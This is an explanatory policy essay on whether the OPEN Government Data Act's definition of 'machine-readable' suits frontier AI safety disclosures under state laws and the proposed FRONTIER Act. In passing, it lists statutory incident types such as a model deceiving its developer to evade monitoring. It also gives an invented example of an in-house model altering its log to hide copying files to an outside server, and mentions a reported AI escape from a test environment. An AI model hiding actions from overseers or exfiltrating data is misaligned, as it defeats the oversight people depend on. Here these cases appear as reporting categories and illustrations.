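# Does the OPEN Government Data Act's machine-readability standard suit frontier AI safety disclosures?

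## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Frontier AI models are the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since January 2026, the companies that train them have been legally required in the United States to publish documents about the catastrophic dangers they foresee and to report certain incidents to government. California legislated first, New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and a bill in Congress would replace all three with one federal scheme. Most of the rules concern what a developer must disclose and when. Illinois also requires some of the published summaries to be in a "machine-readable format", but its law doesn't define the term. The OPEN Government Data Act of 2019, a federal law, does define it, but Congress wrote that definition for the government's own data.

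### The laws and their thresholds

The three states define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. All three states impose heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

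The laws deal only with catastrophic risk, and they define it narrowly. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover bias, privacy or copyright, which take up much of the public argument about AI.

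| Measure | Dates | "Large" developer | Incident reports go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force January 1, 2027 | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
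| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; in force January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (a bill) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within 72 hours |

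The state laws probably resemble one another by design. Dunne (2026) describes them as what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, with shared scope and definitions. New York is the clearest example. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she later signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same law firm argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models in those states and everywhere else at once.

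Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent third-party audit. The framework and audit duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do not take effect until January 2028, but the Act has no such delay for transparency reports. The machine-readable clause is in the transparency-report provision, so on the face of the text it applies from January 1, 2027. For the first year, large developers must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. Presumably they will use the framework they already publish for California.

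Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill's referral to two House committees on the day of introduction and no later action. The bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but changes the test of developer size. A laboratory that has spent billions on development but earned little so far could fall below the states' revenue threshold and still be "large" under the bill. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over 36 months would be "very large" and would have to retain a federally licensed organization to assess their safety practices continuously.

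The bill contains its own machine-readable clause and would displace state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the preemption section is aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the meaning of "machine-readable" for AI developers would become a question of federal law.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent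 committee of the board.

The accord itself had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirement, so outsiders have no right under it to see what the auditors find.

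### Four kinds of document

Most of the other documents follow from the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". In it, a developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. Leading companies were publishing these frameworks before any law required them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that all nine require developers to write and publish one. The California law lists ten topics the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic, the measures that follow when a model reaches one, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which could be stolen), and risks from models the company uses only in-house. Large developers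 must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

The California law requires developers to publish the framework on their websites, where anyone can read it, but does not specify a file format. In practice, developers post a web page or a PDF, usually several dozen paragraphs of policy prose with a few tables.

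Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model no later than the day they deploy it. Every frontier developer must include a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and the restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. The Illinois clause covers these summaries. A developer may include all of this information in a larger document such as a system card, the long report on testing and behavior that companies already release with major models, typically as a PDF. The items a regulator cares about can therefore be many pages into a document written for several audiences.

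Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. They must issue a transparency report when they deploy a model, which means making it available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company requires no public report. For those internal models, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, every three months by default.

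Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to government, which does not publish the reports. The statutes list four kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Under the state laws, unauthorized access and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition, so developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was harmed.

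Members of the public can also file reports. In California, they and developers use a secure online portal, which also takes the summaries on internal use. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to the portal. New York and Illinois have each told an agency to set up a reporting channel. All three states exempt developers' reports from public-records requests. Anonymized and aggregated information is released in an annual report, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

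The bill also has developers report incidents confidentially, and its annual report to Congress and the President would contain only anonymized totals. Some of the bill's supporters have described it as though it did more than this. Announcing the bill, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment and called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

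Training-run disclosures are the least settled of the four. They would cover the computing power and data sources used to make a model, and perhaps the dates and hardware. None of the three state laws requires such a document. A separate California requirement comes closest. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, developers of generative AI systems must post documentation on their websites about the data they used for training. That requirement covers far more than frontier models.

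Transparency reports also do not have to state the amount of computing power used, even though all the legal duties depend on whether a model is above 10²⁶ operations. A reader with every required public document may therefore still be unable to tell whether a model is over the threshold. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. They told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the law's definitions, whether people other than the developer can verify which models the law covers.

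Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind California's approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies the means to check. If this account is right, the form of a disclosure matters because it affects how much checking anyone can do.

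### From a sentence to a record

Suppose an invented company, Example Labs, has the following to report. "On March 2, 2027, a model that we use in-house to write software altered its own activity log, apparently to hide from our monitoring team that it had copied files to an outside server." This is free text, ordinary prose that a person can read and that needs no agreement in advance about how to write it. The same incident as structured data might look like this:

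| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| incident_date | 2027-03-02 |
| developer | Example Labs |
| qualifying_reason | deception_of_developer |
| internal_use | yes |
| description | The model altered its activity log, apparently to hide that it had copied files to an outside server. |

Each row is a field, which holds one named piece of information. The schema is the published description of the fields. Under it, Example Labs would enter incident_date as year, month and day, internal_use as yes or no, and qualifying_reason as one of four values, each defined to match one of the four kinds of incident in the statute. A fixed list of values like this is called a controlled vocabulary. An official with five hundred such records could count the incidents that involved internal use almost instantly, whereas if the same information came as five hundred sentences, a person or program would have to read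 each one and decide whether it counted.

Agreeing on data types matters because programs can misread numbers, including those in the laws themselves. When a program extracts their text, it can garble the 10²⁶ threshold. The Illinois act's threshold comes out as 1026, the New York bill's as 10º26, and the House bill's as a 10, a multiplication sign and a 26, which literally means 260 operations. A lawyer who knows the field will see what the drafters meant, but a simple program that compares a model's computing power with the garbled threshold will get the wrong answer and may not flag an error.

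The record also has a weakness. Example Labs wrote "apparently" in the sentence because it was inferring the model's purpose from what the model did. That doubt appears only in the description field, which is free text inside a structured file. The entry deception_of_developer has no qualifier, so anyone who counts entries will count this one as a definite case of deception.

The OPEN Government Data Act's definition of machine-readable data has two requirements, one for each side of this example: a computer must be able to process the format easily without human intervention, and no semantic meaning may be lost. Should safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and training-run disclosures have to meet that standard?

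## What "machine-readable" means in the OPEN Government Data Act

The OPEN Government Data Act is Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019), which became law on January 14, 2019. It counts data as machine-readable if they are "in a format that can be easily processed by a computer", if this can happen "without human intervention", and if "no semantic meaning is lost" in the process. Congress did not list approved formats or provide a test for deciding whether a file qualifies. The federal government's glossary entry, *Machine Readable File*, repeats the definition almost word for word and adds nothing. Anyone applying the standard therefore has to rely on its wording and on what the government has done under this definition and earlier ones.

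### The definition, phrase by phrase

A format is the set of rules by which a file stores information. PDF fixes how a page looks. CSV (comma-separated values) stores plain tables, with one line per row and commas between the cells. The definition concerns data "in a format", but the file type alone often doesn't determine whether data meet it. For example, JSON, which stores information under named fields, can hold a carefully labeled table or a single unbroken essay.

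The phrase "easily processed by a computer" doesn't specify the kind of processing. Displaying a page, searching it, adding up a column and comparing two companies' results are all processing, and a file can be good for one of these and useless for another. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal information policy, addressed this in its 2025 guidance M-25-05, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025). The guidance tells agencies to choose a format "appropriate for the underlying data type and its intended use". That seems sensible, but it means that agencies must decide what a file is for before anyone can judge its format.

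"Without human intervention" presumably means that nobody has to open each file and retype, correct or interpret its contents, though somebody still has to write the program that processes them. The definition doesn't require a shared schema, so ten companies could publish the same kind of test result under ten different sets of field names. Each file may be machine-readable by itself, but a person would still have to work out which field is which for each company. Language models can also now read a PDF and fill in a form from it, which they couldn't do when Congress wrote the definition, and this has made "without human intervention" harder to apply.

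The condition about semantic meaning is the unusual part. Semantic meaning is what information conveys rather than how it looks, but formatting sometimes carries meaning too. Suppose Example Labs keeps its test results in an Excel spreadsheet and colors a row red when the testers doubted the result. Saving the spreadsheet as CSV keeps the numbers but loses the colors, because CSV doesn't store formatting. The new file is easier to process, but its users can't tell which results the testers doubted. The Government Publishing Office (GPO)'s *Congressionally Mandated Reports Submission Guidelines* (2023) require agencies to contact the office before submitting spreadsheets that contain formulas, charts or custom styling, perhaps with losses like this in mind.

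"Lost" also implies a comparison, and Congress didn't specify one. We could compare the file with its source document to see whether everything survived, or compare what a program gets from the file with what a careful human reader would get. A plain-text copy of a report does well on the first comparison but badly on the second.

### Data, data assets and open formats

The Act defines "data" broadly, as "recorded information, regardless of form" or medium. A photograph, a spreadsheet and a fifty-page policy document are all data, so the term "machine-readable" can in principle apply to any of them.

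The duties to publish apply to a narrower category of information. The Act uses "data asset" for any data elements or data sets that can be put together as one collection. A public data asset is one that the federal government maintains and has released or may release, including anything a person could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). An open Government data asset is a public data asset that is machine-readable, is or could be available in an open format, has no restrictions on reuse other than intellectual property rights, and follows an open standard maintained by a standards organization.

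Congress used "open format" without defining it. Young defined it as a format that is machine-readable, works on any platform, and is free for anyone to use, copy and adapt. This definition adds independence from a vendor to machine-readability. Software can process a Microsoft Access database fairly easily, but the format is proprietary, so the guidance tells agencies to offer such data in a format like CSV, JSON or XML (which wraps each piece of information in a named label). The Illinois clause requires only a machine-readable format. On its text, a developer could comply by using a proprietary format and granting no license to reuse the contents.

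### From the 2013 order to the 2025 guidance

The term is older than the Act. In December 2009, OMB told agencies to publish information in open formats that were, among other things, "platform independent" and "machine readable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026). On May 9, 2013, President Obama issued an executive order titled "Making Open and Machine Readable the New Default for Government Information". In *No Mention of PDF in Executive Order Making Open and Machine Readable*, a GovLoop blogger found no reference to PDF in the order and wondered how effective it would be without specifics about formats. The blogger added that there may always be some question whether data scraped from a PDF agrees with the source.

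OMB issued the detailed policy, M-13-13, *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013), on the same day. It explained machine-readable in a parenthesis as "reasonably structured to allow automated processing". It limited "data" to structured information, as distinct from "content" such as press releases and fact sheets. Agencies could turn content into data by dividing it up, for example by splitting a web fact sheet into its title, body text, images and related links. The body text is still one block of prose after the split, so a program could list the titles of a thousand such fact sheets, but the split would not help it extract the facts in them.

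Representative Derek Kilmer and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the first version of the OPEN Government Data Act in April 2016, and it already defined data broadly as recorded information. The law that Congress eventually passed codified portions of M-13-13, as the Congressional Research Service's *The OPEN Government Data Act* (2022) notes. But Congress dropped the memorandum's requirement of structure from the definitions of both "data" and "machine-readable", and added the condition about meaning. On paper, the standard now covered more material and set a stricter requirement for it. It's hard to tell from the text whether anyone considered how this combination would affect prose.

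The Act required OMB to issue guidance, which took six years. The Congressional Research Service suggests that working through the law's ambiguities may explain some of the delay. OMB issued the guidance, M-25-05, on January 15, 2025, replacing M-13-13. The memo kept the Act's definition of machine-readable but reintroduced a structure requirement through its description of a data asset, which must now consist of structured or semi-structured data, such as rows and columns, XML or JSON.

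| Text | What counts as data | What makes it machine-readable |
|---|---|---|
| M-13-13 (2013) | Structured information | Enough structure for automated processing |
| OPEN Government Data Act (2019) | Recorded information in any form | Easy processing without human intervention, and no loss of meaning |
| M-25-05 (2025) | As in the Act, but a "data asset" must be structured or semi-structured | As in the Act, in a digital format that suits the data and its use |

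The Congressional Research Service says the 2025 interpretation is narrower than the statute and may let agencies leave out information that FOIA would still require them to disclose. StratML, a project that advocates an XML format for strategic plans, had expected the Act to eventually cover all federal public records.

M-25-05 is fairly specific about tables. An agency should release a spreadsheet in a format like CSV, not as a scanned image or an image-based PDF. It may keep proprietary files such as Excel but should also provide an open version. No single format is mandatory, and an agency may delay converting data when the cost would exceed the benefit. The guidance contains very little about prose. A written report, the kind of document that AI developers publish, will usually not be structured enough to count as a data asset, so the federal government has not really needed to decide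 whether a PDF of one is machine-readable.

### Neighboring terms and rival definitions

"Digitally accessible" is the loosest of the terms people confuse with "machine-readable." A document is digitally accessible if someone can open and read it on a computer. Wikipedia's article *Machine-readable data* distinguishes the two because an online document's contents may be much harder for a program to extract than for a person to read.

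"Searchable" requires more, since a program must be able to find a given string of characters in the file. A search for "biological" in a searchable safety framework will find every occurrence, but it won't show whether the company found a biological risk or ruled one out. Congress used both words in an earlier law on agency performance plans, which StratML quotes as calling for "searchable, machine-readable formats". That suggests the words differ in meaning, though legislative drafters often use near-synonyms together.

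A "structured" file can still fail to convey its meaning if its field names are cryptic or its fields contain long prose passages.

Three other official definitions are useful for comparison. OMB wrote one for Circular A-11, its instructions to agencies on budgets and performance reporting. As the Wikipedia article *Machine-readable data* quotes it, a machine-readable format is one "in a standard computer language (not English text)" that a browser or computer system can read automatically. OMB described PDFs and traditional word-processing files as easy for humans to read but wrote that they "typically are difficult for machines to interpret". It accepted XML, JSON, and spreadsheets with header columns that can be exported as CSV. It also gave HTML, the language of web pages, some credit for labeling the parts of a document, and allowed that a word-processing file could qualify if it had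 enough structural elements.

This definition is easier to apply than the Act's because an official can mostly go by the file type, but it has had exceptions in practice. In the August 2025 edition of the circular, OMB (2025) requires agencies to publish their annual performance plans and reports in machine-readable format. In an Obama-era edition, OMB promised machine-readable information on the government's performance website, but a few lines later told small agencies to produce their plans and reports as PDFs.

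Under the European Union's 2019 Open Data Directive, a file is machine-readable if software can easily extract specific data from it, including individual statements of fact and their internal structure. A PDF of ordinary prose would have trouble meeting this test, because nothing marks where one statement of fact ends and the next begins. Like the American Act, the directive treats openness separately, so a proprietary format can be machine-readable.

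The US rule that makes hospitals publish their prices has the least demanding definition of the three. It requires a digital file that a computer system can import or read for further processing, such as XML, JSON or CSV. A file of prices with meaningless column names would meet that definition. Of these definitions, only the OPEN Government Data Act's explicitly requires that meaning be preserved. That requirement is the main reason to use it as a standard for safety disclosures, but also the main reason it is difficult to apply.

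### How 10²⁶ becomes 1026

The garbled threshold in the Illinois bill is an example of lost meaning. In the engrossed version of SB 315, an official text from before enactment, the 26 in 10²⁶ is a superscript. When ordinary software extracts the text from the PDF, it keeps the four digits in order but discards their size and position, so 10²⁶ becomes 1026.

The true threshold is almost 10²³ times larger than 1,026. An ordinary laptop can perform 1,026 operations in about a millionth of a second, so a program that used the extracted number as its threshold would classify every AI model ever trained as a frontier model.

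The document in this PDF requires AI developers to provide summaries in a machine-readable format. Its text is searchable and every character is correct, but the software lost the layout that marked the exponent. Whether the format is to blame depends on how one reads "easily", because the file records each character's position and better software could use that to recognize an exponent. A developer or legislature could avoid the problem by also giving the number in a data field as 1e26, a notation that most programming languages read correctly.

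Extracting text from a PDF can cause other errors that a person reading the PDF would not see. In the bill, extraction separates the line numbers from their lines and puts them in their own columns, so a citation to a page and line is hard to follow. In the official PDF of the Act, the extracted text between the definitions of "comprehensive data inventory" and "data" includes margin notes ("Deadline. Consultation. Guidance.") and a user name, printed sideways on the page, that comes out in fragments of one to three characters. The Congressional Research Service's primer on the Act has two columns, and extraction can alternate between them line by line, which breaks up the sentences in both.

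### A weak reading and a strong one

The Act's wording supports two standards. On the weak reading, a file is machine-readable if a program can extract its full text, correctly and in order, without human help. On the strong reading, each fact must also have its own defined field, so that a program can act on it without interpreting prose.

To see how much they differ, suppose Example Labs wants to publish one result: "The model completed 12 of 40 hacking exercises, with hints from the testers in three of them." The company could publish it in at least six ways.

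| File | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned PDF | Fails, unless text recognition has added an accurate text layer | Fails |
| Tagged PDF | Passes | Fails for prose; a well-tagged table comes closer |
| Web page | Passes | Fails for prose; a well-labeled table comes closer |
| Spreadsheet with unexplained columns | Passes | Fails until someone defines the columns |
| JSON file holding one long paragraph | Passes | Fails |
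| Chart published as an image | Fails | Fails |

A scanned PDF stores each page as an image, with no text a program can read. Optical character recognition can add the text by guessing each letter from its shape, and GPO refuses reports whose text is not searchable or lacks this recognition. If the software misreads 12 as 72, a program could catch the error because there were only 40 exercises, but a 12 misread as 17 would go unnoticed.

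A tagged PDF contains hidden labels that mark headings, paragraphs, table cells and their reading order. These tags would prevent the primer's jumbled columns. GPO distinguishes a basic level of its archival PDF standard, which preserves the look of a page, from an accessible level with features for reliable text extraction. The tags identify our sentence as a paragraph but don't identify 12 as a number of successes or connect the three hints to it. Similarly, a program can assemble an ordinary web page's headings into an outline but still has to interpret the sentences underneath.

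The spreadsheet has the opposite problem. If its columns are headed r, n and h and contain 12, 40 and 3, a program can do arithmetic on them, but nobody outside the company can tell that h stands for hints. The file never contained that meaning, so none was lost in conversion. The Act addresses this problem for federal agencies in a provision separate from the definition. It requires each agency's data inventory to describe every data asset, "including all variable names and definitions", as far as practicable. GPO similarly asks agencies to define their column and row headers in a separate tab of the spreadsheet.

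Lists of approved formats work worst for the JSON file. Example Labs could paste the whole sentence, or its whole system card, into a single field called "summary". The file type would be acceptable, because JSON is on OMB's list and among the examples in the hospital rule, but a program could extract no more from the file than from plain text.

The chart would show a bar at 30 percent. Software can estimate the bar's height, but the chart leaves out the counts behind it (12 and 40), and also the hints unless someone added a footnote. Young lists "a database of digital images" as an example of structured data, which makes sense for images such as satellite photographs, where the images are the data. But a chart is a picture of numbers that exist somewhere else, and publishing those numbers in a table next to it would fix the problem.

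The breadth of the Act's definition of data favors the weak reading. If prose must be able to qualify as "machine-readable," the term can't require a field for every meaning, because no schema could capture everything in fifty pages of policy. The standard also requires that "no semantic meaning is lost," so under the strong reading a single unlabeled nuance would be enough to fail. Official practice sometimes seems to follow the weak reading too. GPO supports "open, machine-readable file formats" but requires, at minimum, only a searchable PDF.

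Under the weak reading, however, the word "semantic" adds very little. If Congress had only wanted to preserve the text, it could have written "text". The weak reading also fits poorly with Circular A-11, under which an ordinary PDF is the standard example of a file that is difficult for machines to process. And if a person must read every paragraph to find out what a company's tests showed, that is fairly clearly human intervention.

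The strong reading looks more persuasive for tables and other information that already comes in discrete pieces, which is where M-25-05 and the inventory rules push agencies toward it. For prose, the weak reading is probably the only one a publisher could fully satisfy. The 1026 example suggests that it is still a real requirement, since an official PDF of a state's bill fails it. An AI developer that posted its system card as a well-tagged PDF, with the exponents intact, would meet the weak standard, but it would have to republish the findings as labeled fields, with a definition for each, to meet the strong one.

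## Whether the Act's standard reaches AI developers

The OPEN Government Data Act imposes duties on federal agencies, not on companies, so it doesn't restrict the format in which a developer posts its safety framework. It also doesn't cover state agencies, including the emergency-management offices in California and Illinois that receive incident reports. The Act's definition of "machine-readable" matters to developers only indirectly. A developer's report could end up in a federal agency's files, where the Act does apply. A legislature could adopt the definition in a law about private companies. A court or regulator could also use it to interpret a law that uses "machine-readable" without defining it, as the Illinois law does.

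### Reports in a federal agency's files

The Act applies to data that the federal government maintains, no matter who produced it. If a company sends a report to an agency, the report can become part of the agency's data assets. If it does, the agency, rather than the company, must publish it in a machine-readable format, but only the parts that the agency has released or may release. What it may release depends largely on FOIA, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions.

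Exemptions 3 and 4 matter most for safety reports. Exemption 3 protects records that another statute specifically keeps secret, and Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An incident report filed in confidence would often qualify. The OPEN Government Data Act requires OMB to consider, in its guidance, whether a data asset contains information that an agency could withhold under Exemption 4.

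Whether the OPEN Government Data Act's standard reaches AI developers is mostly hypothetical for now, because reports under the three state laws go to state offices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) would have developers and their assessors send several kinds of document to the new Under Secretary of Commerce, and would protect some of these documents more than others.

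| Document sent to the Under Secretary | Protection in the bill |
|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Only staff with a specific need to know may see them; no FOIA exemption |
| Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Only staff with a specific need to know may see them; no FOIA exemption |
| Unredacted copies of documents that developers redacted for publication | No FOIA exemption |
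| Assessments of very large developers by licensed organizations | Express FOIA exemption |

The limit on staff access to incident reports probably wouldn't trigger Exemption 3. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new secrecy statute to cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, and the access limit doesn't. The Under Secretary would have to justify withholding each report under Exemption 4 or another exemption. The bill expressly exempts assessments, but even that provision cites FOIA as a whole rather than the paragraph. A court might well honor it anyway because its purpose is obvious, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by citing the paragraph number.

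Exemption 4 should cover trade secrets in the unredacted copies. It is less clear that it would cover passages a company redacted for public safety, such as details about biological weapons, because that information may have no commercial value.

State incident reports could also reach the federal government, because the Illinois General Assembly allowed state officials to forward them. The Illinois public-records exemption wouldn't protect the federal copies, so a federal agency would need a ground under FOIA to withhold them.

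Even a report that an agency could release may not count as a data asset, because OMB's 2025 guidance requires some structure. A database built from a web form would qualify, but a folder of PDF reports probably would not. The Act also requires agencies to plan for new data-collection systems to be available in an open format. A reporting portal at the Commerce Department should therefore produce structured records from the start, and developers would meet the standard by filling in the form.

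Much of that database would stay confidential. But FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and the OPEN Government Data Act likewise covers parts of data assets. If incident records were structured, an official could release the date and type of incident and withhold the description, without going through a narrative report line by line. Developers might object that a date alone could identify them, since there are only a few companies.

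### How Congress applied the definition to financial companies

Congress has extended the definition to private companies once before. The Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, gives "machine-readable" the same meaning as in the OPEN Government Data Act. It requires nine financial agencies to agree on common standards for the data that companies file with them. As far as practicable, the standards must make the data searchable and machine-readable, and schemas must define what the data mean. RegAlert's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) summarizes the agencies' rule as requiring standards that are machine-readable, nonproprietary and "documented with clear semantic metadata". The original definition forbids the loss of meaning but doesn't require anyone to document that meaning.

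The definition did not change any company's filings by itself. According to KPMG, the agencies first set joint standards, and then each of them, except the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Treasury, issues its own rule adopting the standards for particular filings. The law gave the agencies two years to set the joint standards, and they took about three and a half. They published the joint rule on June 25, 2026, and it took effect on October 1, according to the *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards Final Rule* (2026), a notice from FHFA, the housing finance regulator. The securities regulator, the SEC (2026), explains that the joint rule changes no reporting requirement until the agencies take further action. Emily Brock of the Government Finance Officers Association told O'Donnell (2026) that she was "pleasantly surprised" by the absence of mandates, in *SEC establishes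 joint data standards as required under FDTA*. FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* reports that data experts expect fewer errors and more reliable output from AI, but only once agencies implement the standards.

The joint rule sets standards for small, discrete items, including identifiers for legal entities, codes for financial products and date formats. Even these caused some difficulty. The agencies dropped a proposed standard for identifying financial instruments, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It would presumably be harder to agree on a standard way to record a safety finding such as "the model showed early signs of deceiving its evaluators".

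This law will eventually apply to some AI developers. Mayer Brown lists public companies' periodic reports to shareholders among the filings the law covers, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta file such reports. But they file them because they have shareholders, and the joint rule has no standard for safety tests or incidents involving a model.

An AI law could adopt the definition just as easily, by giving "machine-readable" the meaning it has in section 3502 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. Someone would still have to write the schema. Financial regulators took years to complete a first step, even though companies in their field already file standardized accounts, which suggests AI developers would wait a while for a usable format.

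### Borrowing the definition for an undefined term

When a law leaves a term undefined, a court usually starts with the term's ordinary meaning and may look at how related laws use it. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, the definition in section 3502 would be an obvious one to consult. Congress wrote it for a law about publishing information and used it again in 2022 for information from companies.

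There is a decent argument against applying the federal definition of "machine-readable" to the FRONTIER Act. Section 3502 defines terms for one part of the Code, which concerns federal information policy. The FRONTIER Act also gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning it has in a 2020 statute. A developer could argue that the Act's drafters would have borrowed the strict definition of "machine-readable" too if they had wanted it. On balance, the federal definition seems like a plausible guide for a court, but not a binding one.

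A court in Illinois would have less reason to apply the federal standard, which was written for federal agencies, to a state rule for companies. It might look first at the state's own open-data law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Open Operating Standards Act*. That law doesn't define "machine-readable" either, but it defines "data" as statistical or factual information in a list, table, chart "or other non-narrative form". This definition would fit risk summaries poorly, since developers mostly write them as narrative. The law as enacted also had a repeal date of January 21, 2019, although the Illinois General Assembly's *20 ILCS 45/5* still lists its definitions among the compiled statutes.

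Regulators could clarify what "machine-readable" means before any court does, but Illinois gave them little express power to do so. Large developers must file a separate disclosure statement about their owners and contacts, in a form that the state's emergency-management agency prescribes. The Illinois law gives the agency no such power over transparency reports. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty for failing to publish a compliant document is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The Attorney General could publish an informal interpretation of the term. Without one, a developer facing a penalty could reasonably complain that the law doesn't specify which files are acceptable.

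The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it lets the Under Secretary set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for publications and reports by regulation. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but Congress can still expressly give an agency a choice to make, as the bill does for formats.

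### The Illinois clause and the PDF system card

Section 10(c)(3) of the enacted Illinois law requires large developers to provide some summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This requirement covers only the four summaries, on risk assessments and related steps, that they must put in a transparency report.

The clause doesn't cover the framework, incident reports, audit reports or the confidential summaries on internal use. It also leaves out the basic facts in the same transparency report, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, which would be the easiest items to put into labeled fields. The legislature applied the format rule to the part of the report that is hardest to structure, perhaps because people most want to verify that part.

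Law firms have not clarified the term. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) tells clients that large developers' reports must include "machine-readable summaries" without explaining the term. It also gives January 1, 2028, as the start date for transparency reporting. That looks like a mistake, since only the framework and audit duties start then. A developer that relied on McDermott's date could go a year without following the format rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says more cautiously that "many" obligations begin in 2028.

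Under the next paragraph of the law, a developer that puts the required information in a system card "shall be deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". Does a card in the usual PDF format therefore satisfy the format rule?

A developer could argue that the format rule does not apply to system cards. The rule applies to summaries "required under paragraph (2)", the paragraph that lists them. On this reading, if a system card puts the developer in compliance with paragraph (2), there is no required summary left for the rule to govern. It would also be odd for the legislature to approve system cards while ruling out their usual format.

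The text supports the opposite reading, though. The system-card provision mentions only paragraphs (1) and (2), which set out the contents of the report, while the format rule is paragraph (3). A developer can comply with the duty to provide summaries and still provide them in the wrong format.

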